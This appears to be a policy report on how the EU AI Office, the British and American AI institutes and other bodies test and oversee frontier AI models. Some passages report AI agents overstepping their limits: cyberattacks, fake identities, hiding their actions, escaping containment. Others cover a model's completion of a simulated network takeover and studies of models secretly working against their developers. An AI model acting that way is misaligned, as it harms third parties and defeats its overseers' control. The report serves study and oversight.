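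Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny added that the Office had sent them requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were the August letters or new ones.

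Requests of this kind fall under Article 91, and the Euronews report included no finding that either company had broken the law.

### Should the Commission be strict from the start?

Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and to start before a major incident forced it to. She thought cyber risks were a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks just because there had been no visible warning.

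The argument is that companies watch what happens to the first offenders. If the Office sends letters for a year and accepts any reply, a provider may decide that a thorough risk assessment isn't worth delaying a release. There is some support for this elsewhere in EU law. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, according to etailment. The fine may not have been the only reason.

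Supporters of a gentler approach can point out that dialogue has already led OpenAI and Anthropic to tell the Commission about their incidents early and hand over documents without a formal demand. A company that expects a fine will let its lawyers answer every question, so the engineers in the safety unit may learn less. Losing the first case in court could also narrow the Commission's powers in every later case. Because the law on testing is so uncertain, Hugging Face would be a risky choice for a first fine.

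The Commission also faces pressure from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Such pressure has no bearing on whether a company broke the AI Act, and a court would not accept it as a reason to treat an American provider more leniently. But the Commission is a political body with a trade relationship to protect, and it can delay a case or settle for commitments without giving the pressure as its reason.

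The August requests show that the Commission can combine both approaches. It sent formal letters to companies that had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to some other providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. This gives companies a good reason to talk to the Office, provided that cooperative companies still face some scrutiny.

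Evaluating one of the leading models would probably be the best next step for both camps. It would be a firm use of the Commission's powers and would provide the evidence the Commission needs before it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It would also be less provocative than a fine and, for a model already on sale, much less exposed to the dispute about testing.

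## How does the unit differ from AI safety institutes, and how do they work together?

Governments had been testing unreleased AI models through AI safety institutes for about two years before the Commission could demand access to such a model. Developers gave the institutes access voluntarily. The British and American institutes have published the most about their work. They have more practice than the EU's safety unit at testing the leading models, but less power to act on the results.

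### The British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two main reasons for having one: developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments could run national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company can hardly check whether its model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon if nobody there is allowed to know the correct answers.

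In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its research is still broader than the name suggests. It covers cyberattacks and the strength of safeguards, but also whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can keep control of them, and how they influence people's views.

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The EU's safety unit has fewer than 40 people in total. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

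The British institute tests models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before wider deployment, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. No British law requires developers to take part. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for stronger international guardrails on 30 November 2026, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

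### The American centre

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turned its focus to American competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. President Trump later ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

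The center's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to test for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The center also examines foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and helps industry write voluntary standards.

The centre signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, a day after reports that the White House was considering some form of advance clearance for new models. Such reports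 would give a company a reason to sign a voluntary agreement, but they may not be why these three signed.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which has no obvious equivalent at the AI Office.

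The centre receives 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

The same story reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The centre's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, but the assessment may predate the halt. In October, the centre still helped to write public guidance on AI incidents.

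### Other institutes

Several other countries have set up institutes. The ones in this table study or test AI, and none of them can fine a developer.

| Country | Host body | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Part of a government agency |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Part of a state-funded research institute, with a basis in the country's AI Basic Act |
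| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | University centre designated by the government |
| Canada | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Government programme that works with outside researchers |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Network of research institutions |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Part of the department |
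| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | Partnership of existing public bodies, without a legal personality of its own |

South Korea probably comes closest to the EU's arrangement. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on developers. The science ministry enforces the Act and oversees the institute, but the institute only tests and advises. France's institute can study a general-purpose model, but because France is in the EU, the AI Office supervises the model's provider.

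### An institute and a regulator compared

| | British and American institutes | EU safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreement with each developer | Legal demand, with fines for refusal |
| Timing | Often before release | Documents around release; formal powers mainly over models on the EU market |
| Publication | Whatever the agreement, national security and the government allow | Limited by confidentiality; no duty to publish evaluations |
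| After a bad result | Advice to the developer and the government | Corrective measures, binding commitments or a fine |
| Who can overrule it | The government; the developer can also ignore the advice | The Commission, and then the EU courts |

AI safety institutes usually see a model before the safety unit does, even though they have no regulatory powers. A developer that gives an institute access before release gets free testing by people with security clearances, and can fix the problems they find without a public dispute. The safety unit may receive the detailed test results up to three weeks after release, and its power to test a model that isn't yet on the market is disputed.

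A weakness of voluntary access is that the developer can end it. Suppose an institute finds that a company's safeguards fail in half of all attempts to bypass them, and the company wants to release the model anyway. The institute can object and warn ministers. It might also publish its findings, if the agreement allows, but the company could then refuse to supply its next model. An institute that depends on five or six developers for nearly all its work has a reason to word its reports gently, even if nobody asks it to.

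The developer is under pressure to cooperate, because a refusal would look bad if the model later caused harm and may lead the government to legislate.

Politicians can overrule both kinds of testers. In July 2026 the British government moved its institute into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This closeness helps the institute get the government's attention. In late November the institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30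 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and had it published the same day.

Critics see more danger in the same move in the United States. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. The report's source, a White House official, said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

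The Commission can also ignore its own testers. It has to give reasons that a court can examine when it orders a provider to act, but if it decides not to act, there may be no public document. The safety unit's findings could then be less visible than those of an institute that is free to publish.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Two British tests from 2026 illustrate these differences in practice. In April, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

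Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are few, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. But the exact rate matters less than the fact that the model can finish the attack at all. A long chain of steps also hides how close a model is to reliable success. If a model completes each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it completes all 32 is *q*^32:

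| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 99% | 72% |

This model is rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry a failed one. But it shows how a modest improvement at each step could turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. A tester who reports only complete successes would miss most of the progress toward that point, which is a good reason to count completed steps as well.

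The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it access, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare against a bank with a security team on duty.

The institute could tell Anthropic about the result, brief ministers and the country's cybersecurity agency, and publish it as a warning to companies with weak defences, but it could not have stopped a release. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model to selected organisations, so this case did not test what would happen if the two disagreed.

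A regulator with the EU's present powers could have gone further, provided the model was on the EU market. It could have demanded Anthropic's own test logs, repeated the attack with defenders in the network, and required safeguards such as vetting customers before any wider release. But the Commission needs its own evaluation before it can order such safeguards, so it could not have relied on the British result alone. It could have used that result as a reason to start an evaluation, or the scientific panel could have used it as material for an alert.

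In April, however, the Commission's enforcement powers were still almost four months away.

### Nineteen actions nobody had approved

In the other test, the institute ran AI agents 122 times with access to the live internet and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. Eastern Eye, which seems to be describing the same work, reported that AI systems had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden what they were doing, all without being told to.

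If each of the 19 actions came from a different run, about 16 per cent of runs went wrong, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 23 per cent. If one agent took several of them in a row, the share would be lower. Neither figure applies directly to ordinary use, because the rate depends on the tasks. An agent that encounters a locked website on every task has more chances to break a rule than one that books restaurant tables.

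Testing on the live internet makes the result more convincing in one respect, because an agent sees fewer signs that it is in a test. But it also risks harming people who never agreed to take part. A regulator that ran such a test would need to watch the agents closely and be able to stop them at once. If an agent escaped onto somebody's server, it would be embarrassing for the regulator to then fine a company for poor containment.

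The institute can send each developer the records of what its agents did and suggest changes, but the developer decides whether to retrain the model. The institute can also warn other governments about behaviour that several models share.

A regulator would first have to classify the 19 actions, which is difficult. An agent that opens a false account but never uses it has probably not caused the actual harm that makes an event a serious incident under the AI Act, so the provider would have no deadline for reporting it. The AI Office could still ask the provider for its records of such behaviour and check whether its risk assessment covered loss of control. If the assessment left out a problem that appears this often, the Office might have a case under Article 55.

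American guidance would cover these actions more directly. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator set. The guidance also covers near misses.

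An action doesn't count as "uninstructed" if an outsider tricked the agent into it, for example by hiding commands on a web page. On the live internet, testers would therefore have to read each record to find out whether the agent was tricked or strayed from its task by itself. Both may be alarming, but they need different fixes.

The United States has a better and broader definition of an incident, but its practices are voluntary, so nobody has to use it. The EU can compel companies to report incidents but defines them more narrowly. The AI Office could use the American wording when it next asks a provider for information.

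### Europe's access to Mythos

The launch of Mythos showed how much voluntary access depends on existing relationships. Anthropic gave the preview to a limited group of organisations, most of them American, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The British institute had the model early enough to publish its results within days. The Commission was in talks with Anthropic but did not have comparable access.

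Anthropic's reason for limiting access was sensible, since each additional user makes a leak of the model more likely. But European hospitals and power companies run much the same software as American ones, with much the same flaws, and EU authorities had to judge the danger largely from what Anthropic and the British had written about it.

Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. ENISA helps member states prepare for attacks and coordinates the handling of software flaws, so a model that finds flaws could be useful to it. But ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act. A team there might use Mythos to find a hole in a widely used email server and warn its makers, without assessing whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate. The AI Office is responsible for that assessment, and access for one EU body does not automatically extend to another.

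The offer would also help supervision if its terms let ENISA share its findings with the safety unit. If Anthropic allowed only defensive work and controlled what ENISA passed on, the safety unit might learn little more than it could from a published report.

Today, the AI Office could probably demand a model like this only if the model is on the EU market, which means that a company has supplied it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The definition has no minimum number of customers, so a preview for three European banks could be enough, while a preview only for American companies probably would not be. A developer that wanted to avoid the AI Office for a few months could start with customers elsewhere, and European defenders would then be among the last to get the model. Voluntary access would be valuable in this situation.

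### The international network

Institutes began to coordinate formally in November 2024, when ten founding members met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office, which represents the EU, is an unusual member because it can punish the companies whose models the others test at the companies' invitation.

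The British and American institutes were already working together. They had agreed in April 2024 to make their testing methods compatible and had then run several joint exercises, according to the AI Safety Institute, the British body's name at the time. They later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release.

The network has run three exercises of its own, mainly to learn how to test:

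- In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open model from Meta on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in method could change the results.
- In the second, led by Singapore in 2025, members tested two open models in ten languages. The safeguards were on average slightly weaker outside English, and the members found that AI models used to grade the answers needed human checking.
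- In the third, also in 2025, they tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Besides comparing scores, they found that testers need to read what an agent did along the way, since the final result alone can be misleading.

The Commission took part in the second and third.

The finding on small differences in method sounds dull, but it is important for a regulator. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 per cent of single attempts at a break-in. One institute gives it a single try per network and reports 20 per cent. Another gives it five tries and counts a success if any of them works. If the tries are independent, it will report

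1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent.

Both figures are correct. A company facing a fine would quote the lower one and ask why the AI Office's number is three times as high. If the institutes had agreed beforehand how many tries to allow and how to report them, the Office could defend its result more easily. A method that ten governments have tried is also better evidence of the state of the art than one the safety unit invented alone.

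In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name describes a narrower purpose, improving the science of testing, and does not commit members to a common view of which risks matter or what to do about them. The members probably had to accept this to keep the United States involved. The safety unit may not lose much, because shared test methods are the part of the network's work that it can use most directly.

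The network doesn't give the AI Office access to any company's unreleased model. Each institute negotiates its own agreements, and the three joint exercises used models that anyone could obtain.

### What may a regulator share?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. The duty also covers documents that providers of general-purpose models submit. Without it, companies would be more likely to resist requests for information.

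The article does let the Commission share confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU, where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The British and American institutes are the most useful partners, but they are not regulators in the ordinary sense, so the Commission may not be able to share information with them under this provision. A generous reading of the term might include them as the public bodies responsible for advanced AI. Relying on that reading would be risky for the Commission, because a company whose secrets leaked could go to court.

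Some information is much easier to share. The safety unit can discuss published research, its general approach to elicitation and the statistics of rare behaviour without revealing anything about a company. It can also share tests that the Commission owns, although each extra copy makes a leak more likely. A company can also agree to let the Office and an institute share information about it, which would spare its engineers from answering the same questions twice.

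Institutes also have difficulty sending information to the safety unit, because they receive models and documents under agreements that limit what they may pass on. But the AI Office may not need the documents themselves. A British tester might be able to mention, without revealing any secrets, that a certain kind of agent tends to open false accounts. The safety unit could then ask providers on the EU market for their own records of that behaviour.

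Developers would notice if this happened often. A company that receives a formal letter from the AI Office a week after every session with the UK institute may end the sessions. The institutes therefore have reason to keep some distance from the AI Office, and to share what they learn about testing more readily than what they learn about a particular company.

Cooperation with the British institute looks more promising at the moment than cooperation with the American centre. On 30 November Burnham said he was opening up the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards. The American centre's mandate includes representing US interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST. The centre and the AI Office can still compare methods for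 measuring whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but the centre seems less likely to help the AI Office prepare a case against an American developer.

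## Should the testers sit inside the regulator or outside it?

Unlike the EU, Britain has an experienced testing institute but no regulator for model developers, and British research groups disagree about whether the institute should become one. Much of the published argument about where testers belong is therefore about Britain, but it also applies to the EU.

Some of this argument is about what powers the testers have more than where they sit. When a food inspector suspects a restaurant, a public laboratory tests a sample that the restaurant must hand over, but the laboratory has no power to close the restaurant. A government could likewise give an AI safety institute a legal right to access models but no power to punish anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement. Safety institutes and other third parties would test models,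 perhaps with access to the weights, and a regulator could eventually use the results to decide whether a company may release a model.

### Arguments for putting testers inside

The argument about access comes mainly from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, its *Safety first?* concluded that the British safety institute was not adequately assuring that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace voluntary cooperation. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute went further and asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene after harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

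Voluntary access also makes refusals easy to hide. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to let the British institute test a model before release. Suppose a company submits three models and holds back a fourth, the one that worries its own staff most. Outsiders would see three reassuring reports and no sign that a fourth was missing.

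The usual reply is that governments can get access without a formal power to require it. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate, because companies that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. But the threat has to remain believable. The British minister Kanishka Narayan has maintained it by saying that the government would consider mandatory testing before release if existing mechanisms failed, as UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reported.

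Supporters of putting testers inside the regulator also want findings to lead to action without a handover. In its 2026 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the British institute's technical ability but described it as disconnected from regulatory action. If a British tester finds that a model's safeguards fail, someone else has to understand the result, believe it and have the power to respond, whereas a tester in Brussels can join the case team.

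*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a similar case for the use of general-purpose AI by the police. It calls for a single independent body to gather evidence and decide when there is enough to justify using a system. But it also warns that such a body may become the only one able to judge its own evaluations. A case team that has spent a year on a model may be slow to notice that a crashed tool distorted its main result. If an outside institute did the testing, someone at the regulator would at least give its report a second reading. The EU can reduce this risk by having members of the scientific panel or other outside experts check important tests, though it isn't required to.

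The third argument is that people who write rules learn from people who run tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the governments it covers increasingly require tests but in most cases do not address what counts as passing. A company could meet a duty to "carry out red-teaming" by having one person test a model for an afternoon. Someone who has spent weeks trying to break a model would probably ask for a minimum level of effort.

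Outside institutes can also advise rule-writers, and the American centre already helps industry write standards. This takes longer than a conversation between colleagues, but an outside institute can more easily call the official test obsolete, because the team that designed the test has a reason to defend it even after models have outgrown it.

### Arguments for keeping them outside

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes turning the British institute into a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. An engineer at an AI company might tell a visiting researcher that a new model behaves oddly in long tasks, but a lawyer would probably sit in on the conversation if the researcher's employer could fine the company.

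The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their escaped agents before they told the public, although the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. They may have hoped that candour would count in their favour. Companies can also be secretive towards people who have no power over them. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

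Companies would still have other reasons for secrecy if the testers had no power to fine them. Trade secrets may even be safer with a regulator than with a small evaluator whose staff could later join a competitor, because the AI Act requires the Commission to keep them confidential.

Scientists outside a regulator can also publish more freely, at least in principle. A regulator preparing a case has to withhold much of its evidence until the company has replied, and perhaps permanently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* credits the British institute's reports and its open-source testing platform, Inspect, with giving the public more transparency than any other voluntary regime.

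But the American centre cannot fine anyone, and it still stopped publishing its research. Freedom to publish seems to depend more on the government's instructions than on whether a body has enforcement powers. The published summaries that Uuk proposed would also give a regulator's scientists some public record of their work.

Where the testers sit affects hiring. A research institute can offer a machine-learning specialist papers, conferences and early access to new models, while a regulator's work includes case files and deadlines. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* puts more weight on the employer's standing and continuity. On that view, a regulator could attract good people if it looked likely to do important work for a long time, and an institute could lose its appeal if the government reorganised it every year.

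Finally, a separate institute might keep working during a political fight over enforcement. If the United States threatened tariffs over an AI Act fine, the Commission might ask its whole AI safety team to keep quiet for a while. An institute that had never proposed a fine would be a less obvious target.

Recent history gives little support to the argument that testers are safer from politics outside a regulator. The British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The American centre lost a director within days of hiring him. Neither body had enforcement powers. Researchers' protection from politics probably comes from a fixed budget and a mandate in law, which a government can give to a team inside or outside a regulator.

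### Other ways to divide the work

Lawmakers and companies elsewhere have tried several other combinations. The table covers four legal regimes and one voluntary one.

| Regime | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers, with a state institute that studies and assesses risks | The science ministry | Developers for their own tests, the state for the institute |
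| New York's RAISE Act | Developers and any evaluators they choose | A state office makes rules; the Attorney General sues | Developers, including the office's costs |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers; a private auditor checks their compliance | The Attorney General and the courts | Developers, including the auditor's fee |
| California's auditor registry and verification scheme | Private auditors, if a company hires one | A state agency decides who qualifies as a verifier | Usually the company under assessment |
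| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists chosen by the developer | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders |

### South Korea and New York

South Korea's testers work in a safety institute alongside the science ministry, which enforces the AI Basic Act. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the minister is to establish, designate or operate such an institute under the act, although the country had already opened one in November 2024.

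*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposed changing Article 12 of the Act so that the institute could evaluate AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF supported more public testing even though it wanted to replace many of the Act's documentation duties with measurable outcomes.

Korean developers have little reason to fear the institute now. The ministry planned to suspend fines for a time after the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). If fear of fines makes companies secretive, the institute should be learning a good deal from them now, and noticeably less once fines begin. Comparing the two periods would be one of the few direct tests of the trust argument.

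New York's office is nearly the opposite, with legal tasks but no testers. The RAISE Act creates it inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. The Act's main duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold.

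The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the office a good supply of documents. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The EU's safety unit has no such regular source of information about models that a company uses only internally.

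The Act doesn't let the office test a model, though. Suppose a developer reports that its internal programming agent is unlikely to escape because it behaved well in 100 trials. A competent reader would know that 100 clean trials prove little about rare failures. The office could write a rule requiring more detail in future summaries, but it could not run the next 3,000 trials itself.

The office can't impose the larger penalties either. It can fine a developer 1,000 dollars a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. If a developer commits a more serious violation, such as failing to follow its own safety framework, the state's Attorney General has to sue. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. The Attorney General would presumably need to hire experts to explain the technical evidence to a judge, so a New York finding might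 pass through three organisations before it had any effect.

### Private auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require an independent audit of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must understand the safety of advanced models and state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act.

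The auditor examines compliance and internal controls, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the company's tests. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to run 50 cyberattack tests before each release, and runs all 50 with a time limit so short that no model could succeed. An auditor could report full compliance with that promise without learning what the model can do, though a good auditor might criticise the time limit.

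The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it left the state Senate, has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. A company may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The X Radio reported that lawmakers had clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

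The company still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. State officials receive only a redacted report, so they would struggle to notice a lenient audit. The EU's safety unit gets unredacted documents from companies that signed the Code of Practice, so it is in a better position to check their audits.

The penalties are also small. A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, compared with a ceiling of 3 per cent under the AI Act. Reputational damage would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

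California is setting rules for AI auditors without yet requiring companies to hire them, and it may never do so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The other, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organizations charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. It also states that no company has to use one.

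Under the first version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version would have set up a state commission on AI safety. Lawmakers dropped the certificates and then the commission. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm, but it does not settle the case.

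The bolder version resembled an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which governments would license private testing companies and require developers to hire one. The testers would compete for contracts, which should encourage them to find better methods, and the government could withdraw a bad tester's licence. This is an attractive way to get more testers quickly, but a developer choosing between two licensed testers has a reason to prefer the more lenient one. To catch lenient testing, the government needs staff who can repeat a test and recognise when the first tester didn't try very hard. With a market for testing, a regulator would therefore do less testing itself but would still need a technical team.

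Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She sees the Californian laws as groundwork for later duties, so the voluntary scheme may become mandatory.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most unusual arrangement puts testers inside the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work within his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House agreement that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

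Anthropic has gone furthest. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

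OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

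In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi approved of OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives them only "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

Even so, these evaluators may see things that no regulator has yet seen. A tester who receives a finished model can measure how often it deceives its users. Someone who sits near the engineers may also learn that a change to the training rewards made the deception more common, and that a colleague objected at the time. That would help a lot in judging whether the company assessed its risks properly.

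Six people can't read everything, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Suppose the team has time to read a random tenth of a company's internal risk documents, and five documents mention a serious problem. The team would more likely than not miss all five. A helpful employee could improve the odds considerably by pointing out the right folder.

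Employees may hesitate to do so. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is right.

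Funding is another problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would reduce the conflict of interest but limit the work to what donors will support.

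Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can warn the public, but Anthropic decides how to respond. The AI Office could make such warnings more useful by treating each critical report as a reason to send the company a request for information.

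### France's nuclear merger

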